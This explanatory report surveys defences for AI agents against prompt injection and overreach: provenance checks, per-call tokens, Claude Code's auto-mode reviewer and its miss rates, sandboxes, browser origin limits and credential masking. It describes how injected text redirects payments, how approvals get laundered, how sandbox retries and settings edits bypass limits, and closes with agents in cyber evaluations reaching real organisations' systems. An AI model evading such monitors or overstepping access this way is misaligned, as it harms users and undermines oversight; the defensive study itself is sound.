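Kim and colleagues' system, Prompt Flow Integrity, also keeps outside text away from the model that plans the task. It divides the work between a trusted agent, which has the user's full access, and an untrusted agent, which reads outside text with few or no tools. The trusted agent refers to untrusted data by placeholders such as "#DATA0". If it uses a placeholder in an action that the untrusted agent could not perform itself, the system alerts the user and shows the actual value, its source and how the agent would use it.

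On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks affected 81.44% of tasks without this protection and none with it. These attacks included false information as well as planted instructions. But Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the user got an alert, because the user might refuse. The result therefore shows that the attacks triggered alerts, but it doesn't show whether users would have made the right decision. The system raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every tool call.

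They also report no false alarms, but this is because they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data is about to enter a privileged action, even if the data is harmless. For example, a user who asks for a news summary by email gets an alert even when the article is harmless.

### A genuine bill and a forged one

In the bill payment, the check has to accept the account number from the file. ToolFence works well here if the stranger's message is in an email and the bill is in its own file. Unlike NOMOS, it allows a payment to the account in the bill without anyone having verified the biller beforehand, and it refuses a payment to the account in the email.

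The result is less clear if the message is inside the bill file. Li and colleagues describe a check that requires a derived argument to appear in its source's output, or in a specified field of that output. If the invoice has a separate field for the account number, the check can distinguish the biller's account from one mentioned elsewhere. In a plain text file, both numbers come from the source the user named, so either could pass the check.

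An attacker can redirect a payment with a forged bill, without using prompt injection. Suppose the attacker sends an invoice that looks like the supplier's but gives the attacker's account, and the user saves it and asks the agent to pay it. Under ToolFence's instructions for reviewing individual calls, a request to pay a named bill authorises the recipient and amount in that bill. The payment therefore satisfies the rule and, in a sense, the user's request. Checking provenance can show that the account number came from the file, but not that the file is genuine.

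The other systems also require a decision about whether to trust the file. FIDES lets the forged bill through if it labels the file as trusted. If it labels the file as untrusted, it blocks genuine and forged bills alike, and Costa and colleagues attribute many of their failed banking tasks to this blocking. AgentCap refuses the payment unless the policy's author has marked the file's contents as trusted. Prompt Flow Integrity would show the user the account number and the file's name, which helps only if the user can recognise the biller's real account.

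A sponsor can catch the forgery only with evidence from outside the bill, such as a list of verified payees or the account used for last month's payment. Authenticating the sender helps a little. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can verify a sender's address, but an attacker who has broken into a genuine supplier's mailbox can still send a false bill from it.

Even a user's request can contain a value supplied by an attacker. All five unauthorized calls that ToolFence allowed in its test of 285 came from one task, in which the request gave the attacker's account as that of the user's "new landlord". Li and colleagues acknowledge that a check on origins can't distinguish an account the user intended from one that somebody tricked the user into naming.

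### Outside instructions that the user wants followed

When a user asks an agent to log in to a website, the agent may legitimately need to follow the site's instruction to enter a code sent by email. ToolFence treats the user's request as the source of authority, and the site's text only as information about how to carry it out. If the first list of permissions doesn't include reading the code from the mailbox, the reviewer can add it as a necessary step.

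The permission also has to specify where the agent may enter the code. If the agent could enter it on any page, a fake website could obtain it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the check doesn't accept a verification code for one order as evidence for another.

FIDES lets the planning model learn a little about hidden text by asking the second model a question with a fixed set of answers. Costa and colleagues use the example of checking emails for a meeting request. The second model can answer only yes or no, so an attacker who controls the emails can influence the plan by at most one bit. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the details into a variable and the planning model passes them to the calendar. A false yes can still create an unwanted meeting, but it can't make the agent send money. (The tests on AgentDojo didn't use such restricted answers.)

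This method suits tasks whose possible next steps can be listed in advance, but not a request to follow installation instructions from a website, because the text itself has to guide the agent. In that case, Prompt Flow Integrity asks the user whether to trust the text. If the user agrees, the text enters the trusted agent's context unchanged, and any injected instructions in it have the same access to the user's tools as the trusted agent. The user therefore has to check the whole installation guide for injections before approving it.

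### Credentials for the agent

Provenance rules determine whether a call follows from the user's request, but the agent also needs credentials that a service such as a bank or mail server will accept. In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses the user's login and access rights, so the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

Giving the agent a separate identity solves that problem and lets the sponsor give the agent fewer rights than the user has. Many services can also issue access tokens, which are credentials limited to certain operations. A token for Google Drive, for example, can allow reading but not deleting, or cover only particular files. Kim and colleagues give each of their two agents its own token, so the one reading outside text can't open the user's private files even if an injection takes control of it.

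These tokens usually last longer than one action and cover a type of operation. A token for payments generally doesn't specify this payment to this supplier. AgentCap therefore issues a new token for each call the agent proposes:

1. The agent proposes a call and states its purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine checks the tool, the stated purpose, the provenance of sensitive arguments and the agent's record of past behaviour. It also checks that the agent has completed any required earlier steps and doesn't hold permissions that the policy forbids in combination.
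3. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token for one agent and one session. The token states the permitted action and resource, the purpose, when it expires and how many calls it covers.
4. A gateway verifies the signature and confirms that the token is still valid, belongs to this agent and matches the call. It then forwards the call to the tool.

In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent can't extend it, because any change would invalidate the signature.

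The stated purpose provides little security, because the model writes it. A manipulated agent can declare that it is paying a bill while it sends money to a stranger. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the purpose isn't evidence that a call is harmless. Stating a purpose only prevents the agent from obtaining a token for one purpose and using it for another. Protection against paying the stranger comes from checking the recipient's provenance.

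AgentCap also keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent. The score starts at 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call multiplies it by 0.7. After two such calls, the agent loses its permission to change anything, and after three, AgentCap suspends it. The score recovers slowly, since each normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1.

This limits how long an attacker can probe for weaknesses, but it can also stop legitimate work. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. One refused call lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. An injected instruction that AgentCap blocks could therefore prevent the agent from paying the user's real bill.

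### Delegation to other agents

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent. If it simply shares its credentials, the second agent can do everything the first one can. AgentCap instead lets an agent derive a new token from its own, provided that the new token is no broader. Let the original token permit action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, expiry time *e* and *d* further levels of delegation. The derived token's values, marked with a prime, must satisfy

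*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*

Because *d* falls at every level, no chain of delegation can continue indefinitely. The delegating agent signs the new token. When the receiving agent uses it, the gateway checks every signature and limit back to the token that the policy engine issued, and confirms that nobody has revoked any token in between. Agents may exchange messages freely, but a message carries no permission.

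The rule leaves two gaps that a developer would need to close. First, it compares each derived token only with its parent, so a supervising agent with one payment left could give one payment to each of three workers, unless all of them draw on the same count. Second, the token's contents, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list them, don't include the recipient, so a worker with a valid payment token still needs a check on whom it pays.

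### MCP's rules and the human sponsor

According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the authorization rules in the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cover access to a server through OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs limited access to an account. They also cover how a server checks that a token was meant for it. These rules establish whether an agent may connect to a payment server, but they don't standardise checks on the purpose of a call, where its arguments came from, which steps must come first, or which combinations of permissions are dangerous.

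Microsoft's FIDES labels use a general-purpose metadata field that MCP already provides, so programs that don't understand the labels can ignore them. Microsoft wants to agree with the MCP community on a proposal to make labels and policies part of the protocol. Until then, an agent that connects to servers from several suppliers can't count on receiving labels from all of them.

An organisation may also need to identify the person responsible for a payment. If the agent uses the user's login, the bank's records name the user but don't show whether the user or the agent acted. If the agent has its own identity, the records name the agent, and the organisation needs a separate record of the agent's human sponsor.

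AgentCap can supply part of that trail. Each token references the logged decision that produced it, and a delegated token also identifies the agent that passed it on. An investigator could trace a payment back through several agents to the first agent and its session. The token has no field for a person, so the organisation's login system has to record who started the session.

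## Who decides when the rules do not cover a call?

An agent will eventually propose a call that no rule permits but that may be legitimate, such as a payment to a supplier the sponsor has never used. Default deny blocks the call, but the developer still has to choose what happens next.

| Choice | Safety | Time | Completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and tell the agent why | The agent may look for another route to the same effect | One more attempt | The agent may find a permitted way, or leave the task unfinished |
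| Stop the task | The agent can't try again | The task waits until someone restarts it | The user loses the harmless remainder too |
| Ask the user | Depends on how carefully the user reads | Seconds per request, or hours if the user is away | Most work continues |
| Ask a second model | Depends on how often the model is wrong | A short delay and some extra computing | The model blocks some legitimate calls |

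Developers can combine review by a model with review by the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason as the tool's result. The agent is also told to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

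### How carefully people read approval requests

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that users were careless. But users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they push back on some kinds of request.

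In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

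Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. The comparison also doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode would have refused. Still, the gap is very large. Testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

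According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80. Some users in those cases knew the risk and preferred it to answering hundreds of permission requests per session.

People don't necessarily answer more carefully when they get fewer requests, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. One group reviewed every action, and another answered only the requests that a model passed on. A third group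 first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decides | Excess actions blocked | Requests per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model, passing some to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User's standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

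The standing rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. In the second group, the model correctly passed all seven excess actions to the user, but users approved 46% of them.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and a user who welcomes that offer has in effect expanded what the agent is allowed to do. It is harder to believe this of the 15 rule-setters, out of 31 who were asked, who approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The comparison between groups is also imperfect, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters after random assignment had ended.

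### What an approval request should contain

An agent's request for permission can leave out the fact that matters most to the decision. The main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An injected note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

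Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of such requests. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful actions.

| What the request shows | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
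| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of rearranging those facts is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points with a 95% interval that includes zero. Reviewing good requests is also slow. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes. Someone who saw one harmful request in a thousand would probably also read less closely than the volunteers, who saw one in two.

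In the fourth version, a monitor outside the model quotes the user's original restriction, lists the exact tool, file and recipient, and describes in one sentence what the action would do given the earlier steps, with a link to the recorded events. For the bill payment, the request would give the amount and the full account number, quote the instruction to pay the bill in the file, and note that the number came from a message and the user has never paid this account.

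The approval must then apply to that payment and no other. A system can ensure this as follows:

1. The enforcement point holds the call and writes the request from the call's actual arguments, not from the agent's description of them.
2. When the user approves, the system stores the approval together with those arguments.
3. Immediately before execution, it compares the call with the stored arguments. If the agent has changed the account number, the system treats the call as a new one and asks again.
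4. The approval expires after one use.

Without the third step, an agent could obtain consent for one payment and make another. Researchers call this approval laundering.

However, fixing a call's arguments doesn't always determine what the call does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the agent can still edit the script after the user approves, the system has to tie the approval to the script's contents as well.

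### What a model reviewer receives

Claude Code's auto mode has been the default for individual and team subscribers since August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode. Auto mode sorts calls into three tiers. Tools that only read or search run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project folder. All other calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the reviewer.

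In Anthropic's original design, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the tool results, because an attacker's text would arrive there. For example, if a file contains an instruction to send stored passwords to an outside address and the agent obeys, the reviewer sees the user's request and the call that would send the passwords, but not the instruction in the file.

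When Anthropic tested a reviewer that also received the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on actions that exceeded the user's request. A reviewer that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Hiding tool results from the reviewer can't remove all of an attacker's influence, since a manipulated agent still writes the tool-call arguments that the reviewer reads.

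The drawback is that the reviewer can't check where the agent got its information. If an agent cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this drawback to make the reviewer more resistant to prompt injection. It has since given the reviewer some of the missing context in other ways. For example, the reviewer now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

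Users may not know when a model is deciding for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most offered either frequent permission requests or a model reviewer that the user had little control over. Under a setting called "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. OpenAI's Codex had an explicit switch for its reviewer, off by default, but it applied to all tools at once.

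### How often the reviewer is wrong

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the call before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both stages.

| Test | Calls | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary calls, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
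| Real actions beyond the user's request, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

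Retries raise the risk here too. With a miss rate of 17%, at least one of three equally dangerous calls would get through 43% of the time if the attempts were independent. A well-meaning agent usually changes course after a refusal, but the limit of three blocks in a row still allows some retries.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode from outside with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones. Over a third of the 253 actions were file edits, which skip the reviewer. Of the actions that reached it, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

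Ji and colleagues stress that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested an earlier version. But their requests resemble what people really type, and the gap between the two sets of rates suggests that a reviewer's error rate depends heavily on the kind of work it checks. More precise wording did not clearly improve the results within the test.

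Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the reviewer. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate injection test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the same models without it had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, asked for more independent confirmation. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes a researcher's later report of an attack that succeeded in three of five runs.

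### A person and a model look at the same payment

In the bill payment, neither kind of reviewer has much information to judge by. The user is expecting a request to pay 100 dollars. Few people know their biller's account number by heart, so even a user who reads every digit may have nothing to compare it with.

A model that receives only the user's messages and the tool calls is in a similar position. Its input shows that the user asked for a bill to be paid, that the agent opened the file and that the agent now proposes a payment. Only the account number differs between a payment to the biller and one to the stranger. The model can allow both payments or, under Anthropic's instruction to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, block both. If a developer adds the tool results so that the model can compare the account numbers, its input also includes the stranger's message,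 and the claim that the biller has changed banks is plausible enough for the model to accept.

If the sponsor has a record of the biller's real account, ordinary code does this comparison better than either the user or the model. The user is most useful when the comparison fails, and can then do something the model can't, such as phone the supplier.

### Sorting actions by what they can damage

Since attention is scarce, a sponsor has to decide which calls deserve it. One way is to ask whether someone can undo the action and how far its effects spread. Anthropic used these two ideas in a scale for grading harm in real sessions. Zero is a fully reversible action confined to the user's workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Seven includes deleting rows from a live company database, and ten is irreversible harm to a whole company. For an office assistant, the sorting might look like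 this:

| | Affects only the user's workspace | Affects other people, money or shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Edit a document that keeps old versions: run it | Move a shared meeting: run it within set limits and tell the user |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Delete a file with no backup: make a copy first, or ask | Pay a new account, email an outsider: ask a person |

The last cell follows Rittenhouse and Johnson's advice on calls with serious consequences, as reported by Help Net Security. Anthropic, too, still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

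Reading data does not fit well in the table. It changes nothing, but an agent that has read private data could reveal it in later messages, and the reading cannot be undone. Yan therefore records the sensitivity of data separately from the type of action.

Developers can also make some calls easier to decide by having the agent work on a copy. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a coding agent edits a copy of the project, and the user approves once, when the agent wants to merge its changes into the original. In 50 scripted runs of 30 tool calls each, this cut approval requests by 94%, to one per run. No real users took part, so the test doesn't show whether people would inspect the merged result more closely than they inspect single commands. The method also can't help with payments, which can't be tried on a copy first.

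Sorting actions by type can also miss what a particular action does. Ji and colleagues found this problem with file edits, which auto mode exempts because developers can review them through version control. Some of their test folders held files that controlled live jobs and stored data. When the usual command was missing, the agent edited those files instead. The edits deleted things the agent had no permission to delete, even though auto mode treated them as reversible.

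The main objection to sorting single actions is that harmless steps can add up. The file sent to the auditor is a case where every step is innocent by itself. To catch it, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the ancestry *L* of each file. If the agent writes a new file *z′* after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

so the new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares those sources with the user's restriction and answers "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In 120 attack runs with one small model, blocking violations and unknowns cut the number of runs with a harmful effect from 52 to 6, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the researchers removed the monitor's memory of earlier steps, it detected only 20% of the violations that had built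 up over several steps, compared with 86% for the full version.

The monitor needs a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every case the monitor could not decide reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to the user and stating what evidence is missing. Users may struggle with them too. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests, whether they saw the plain log or the arranged version.

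## What happens when an agent can act through a shell, a browser or the network?

A check on the payment tool protects the user's money only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. An agent that can run commands on the user's computer could send the bank a payment instruction from a script. An agent that controls a browser could fill in the transfer form on the bank's website. Neither action passes through the payment tool, so its check can't stop either one. Complete mediation, the principle that every use of authority needs a check, therefore requires a sponsor to find every route to the bank and either check it or close it.

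These other routes are also harder to check. A command, script or mouse click, unlike a payment call, can have almost any effect, and that effect is often not explicit in the action itself.

| Route to the bank | What a check receives | Can it tell the biller from the stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | The tool's name, the recipient and the amount | Yes, if it has the biller's verified account |
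| Shell command | A line of text, sometimes just the name of a script | Not reliably |
| Click on the bank's website | A button or a position on the screen | Only by interpreting the page as well |
| Encrypted connection | The bank's hostname | No |

Developers therefore combine checks on single actions with limits on what the agent's whole environment can reach.

### Why a list of permitted commands is weak

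A shell is a program that runs commands written as text. Coding agents use one to build software, run tests and search files. An allowlist of command names restricts an agent less than it appears to, because many ordinary programs can start other programs or write files. For instance, a command that runs a project's tests executes whatever code the tests contain, and the agent may have just written that code.

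Claude Code lets users write rules that match the text of a command, not just its name, with an asterisk standing for any text. The rule `git log *` permits every command that begins with `git log`, which displays a project's history. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits a line that chains several commands and requires permission for each. It also strips certain wrappers, such as one that puts a time limit on another command, so that the rules apply to the command inside.

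This doesn't cover every program that runs other programs. Some tools run a command inside a prepared development environment, and a rule that permits one of them with an asterisk permits any command after its name, including one that deletes files. The search program `find` can also delete the files it finds or start a program for each one, so in manual mode, where the user approves actions, Claude Code asks for approval of those uses even if a rule permits `find`.

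Restrictions on arguments are also fragile. Anthropic's example is a rule meant to let a download program contact only GitHub. The rule compares the start of the command with GitHub's address, so it fails to match when an option comes before the address or when the command takes the address from a variable. In a blocklist, a missed match can let a forbidden command run. Anthropic says a rule blocking a program covers the form of the command the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

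Developers can at least require the user's approval for doubtful commands. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. ClawGuard, the system by Zhao and colleagues that fixes its rules before a task begins, refers a command to the user if it contains encoded text or other signs of disguise. Both depend on the user reviewing requests carefully, and users pay less attention when requests are frequent.

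### What a sandbox limits

In a sandbox, the operating system restricts the running process, so the limits hold whatever the command's text was. On Linux, Claude Code starts commands through bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the computer. On a Mac, it uses Apple's Seatbelt. According to Anthropic, the limits also cover every script and program that the command starts, which addresses the main weakness of a list of command names.

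In the default settings Anthropic describes, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The list of websites it may contact starts empty. But the command can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user denies access to them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar limits for its coding agent, Codex, whose commands can write only to the current workspace and have no network access unless the user turns it on.

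File limits and network limits depend on each other. A command with unrestricted network access could send the user's login keys to a stranger. If only the network is restricted, a command could regain access to it by altering a program or settings file that later runs with fewer restrictions.

Some files inside the project folder pose the same danger. A command might edit the agent's own permission settings or a Git hook, a script that the version control program Git runs automatically. Claude Code and Codex stop sandboxed commands from changing such files. In Claude Code, the user can lift this protection only by turning off the file limits altogether.

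A sandbox may cover less than its user assumes. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do local MCP servers. If a user bars sandboxed commands from a folder, the file-reading tool can still read files there unless a permission rule also forbids it. For users who want everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in its sandbox runtime or in a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files.

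Several of Claude Code's defaults also allow commands to run without a sandbox. The sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless it is set to exit instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. The user decides whether to allow the retry in manual mode, and the reviewing model decides in auto mode, but if a rule already permits the command, the retry is approved automatically. A rule written to avoid interruptions can therefore also let the command run outside the sandbox. Users and administrators can turn these retries off.

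Codex runs in a sandbox by default and has a separate setting for approvals, so turning off approval requests leaves the sandbox on. One option turns off both, and OpenAI advises against it.

Users often exempt programs that don't work in a sandbox. An exempted command runs with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that if the exemption covers a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

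In earlier versions of Claude Code, a project's settings file could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had turned them off. This mattered most for projects downloaded from strangers. In version 2.1.285, Anthropic gave the user's stricter setting priority.

A sandbox that lets commands connect to the bank can't distinguish a payment to the biller from one to the stranger. It is most useful here for blocking those connections, so that the agent has to use the payment tool, where a check can compare account numbers. A sandbox also does little to protect files the agent is supposed to change, so a manipulated coding agent can still ruin the project it is working on.

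### Which websites an agent may read and act on

A browser agent reads pages, clicks and types for its user, often on sites where the user has already logged in. Browsers have long separated websites by origin (roughly, a website's address), so code from one site normally can't read the user's data on another. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, points out that an agent can undo this separation by reading private data on one site and entering it on another. Parker works on security for Google's Chrome browser, in which the Gemini model can act as an agent.

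Google's design gives each task two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from the origins in a set *R*, and it may click and type only on the origins in a set *W*, where

*W* ⊆ *R*

Information can therefore pass only from sites in *R* to sites in *W*. Suppose a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe. *R* might contain the recipe site and a grocery shop, and *W* only the shop. An injected instruction on the recipe page could change what the agent puts in the shopping cart, but it could not reach the user's webmail, which would be in neither set. The browser can enforce part of this by withholding content from the model, such as an advertisement on the page that comes from an origin outside *R*.

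Chrome's agent can propose new origins during a task, and a gating function approves or refuses them. This function receives no untrusted web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly. When the agent tries to open a page on a new site, the gating function is a variant of the model that reviews the agent's actions. A model's mistake can therefore add a wrong site to the set, unlike a list of payees that a person has verified. Chrome also uses a deterministic check to restrict web addresses written by the model to known public ones, since the model could put private information into an address it makes up.

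The version Parker described in December 2025 was simpler than this design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Google expected to adjust the system once it could see how often the limits interrupted real tasks.

Chrome has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each proposed action based on whether it serves the user's goal. Like the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, the critic doesn't receive the content that could contain an attacker's text. It receives only a description of the action. After repeated vetoes, the agent can return control to the user.

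The user also has to confirm certain steps:

- **Sensitive sites.** Chrome compares the address with a fixed list of sites, such as banks and medical services, and asks before the agent opens one.
- **Logins.** Chrome asks before it signs in with a password from Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.
- **Purchases, payments and messages.** The agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

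The last of these is less certain than the others, as Parker's wording suggests. Comparing an address with a list is simple, but recognising a purchase on an unfamiliar website takes judgement, and Google is still making the classifiers that do this more accurate. Parker gives no attack success rate for any of these layers. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the boundaries.

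### Why rules for arguments don't carry over to clicks

When an agent uses a payment tool, the call that moves the money contains the recipient and the amount. On a bank's website, the agent types the account number into one field and the amount into another, perhaps on separate pages, and then clicks a button. That click contains neither value and may consist only of a screen position. To apply a rule about the recipient or amount, a check would have to work out which button is at that position, what the button does and what the form contains at that moment.

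A check on a browser action gets most of its information from the website. A site can label a button "Continue" and place an order when the agent clicks it, or change the form after the check has read it. The danger is small on a genuine bank's website, but the owner of an unfamiliar shop's website may be the attacker.

Restricting the agent by origin can't solve this, because payments to the biller and to the stranger happen on the same site. Similarly, in webmail the agent reads strangers' messages and sends replies on a single origin, so permission to act there covers messages to outsiders as well as replies to colleagues.

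An agent that controls the whole desktop is even harder to restrict. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, when Claude opens applications and controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop instead of an isolated one, and the user grants permission for each application. Permission to use a spreadsheet program covers both reading a budget and deleting it.

A sponsor can avoid relying on a check of the agent's final click. One way is to have the agent stop before payment, as in Google's illustration, where the agent puts a T-shirt in the cart and the user completes the payment. Another is to let the agent shop in the browser but pay through a tool with typed arguments. The sponsor then has to keep the bank's website out of the agent's permitted sites, or the agent could bypass the tool.

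### Permitted network destinations

A list of permitted destinations works only if the agent's programs can't avoid it. Claude Code achieves this by giving sandboxed commands no direct route to the network. They have to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the hostname of each connection against the list. Some programs, including most database software, ignore the proxy and try to connect directly, so they can't reach even permitted hosts.

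In Codex, one setting turns on network access and another filters destinations. The filter is off by default, so a user who turns on only network access lets commands reach any address. With the filter on, commands can reach no outside destination until the user allows one, and a rule that blocks a destination always overrides one that allows it. OpenAI restricts its own use of Codex in a similar way, allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains.

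The list of allowed hosts can also vary with each command. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent names the hosts that a command needs, and the reviewing model judges them together with the command. Approval opens those hosts only to that command and only while it runs. This is narrower than approving a host for the whole session, but it depends on a model's judgement. Administrators can lock the list to prevent these per-command changes.

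A hostname doesn't reliably show where a connection goes. Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname a program supplies and doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so the program may be able to disguise its destination. For stronger protection, Anthropic suggests a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. The owner of a hostname can also point it to a different address, perhaps one on the sponsor's private network. Codex blocks hostnames that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI says this check can't eliminate the risk and recommends another control at a lower level of the network. Filtering by hostname also doesn't check what the agent sends, so a broad allowlist entry such as github.com, where anyone can open an account, may let private data out.

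### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has. The simplest protection is to remove the credentials. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase uses passwords and keys to install software, and the system deletes them before the agent starts.

Some tasks need a credential throughout, for example to upload finished code. Claude Code can mask it in those cases:

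1. The user names the credential and the hosts that may receive it.
2. Sandboxed commands get a placeholder instead of the real value.
3. When a command sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy checks the destination.
4. If the destination is one of the named hosts, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential.

If credentials are masked, an injected instruction that makes the agent send its access token to an outsider reveals only a useless placeholder. Masking doesn't prevent misuse at the permitted host, where the agent can still use the credential for anything it allows.

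If the user names no hosts for a credential, the proxy supplies it to every permitted destination. A user can also mask only part of a file by writing a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default lets sandboxed commands read the real file, but the user can make it block the file instead.

### Agents that reached real organisations

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents had left the tests they were taking and entered the systems of real organisations. The tests, which ran in environments built by the testing firm Irregular, measured how well models could break into the computers of made-up companies. None of the cases described here was a prompt injection.

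Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, affecting three organisations. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. In the most serious incident, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not find any of the three until late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

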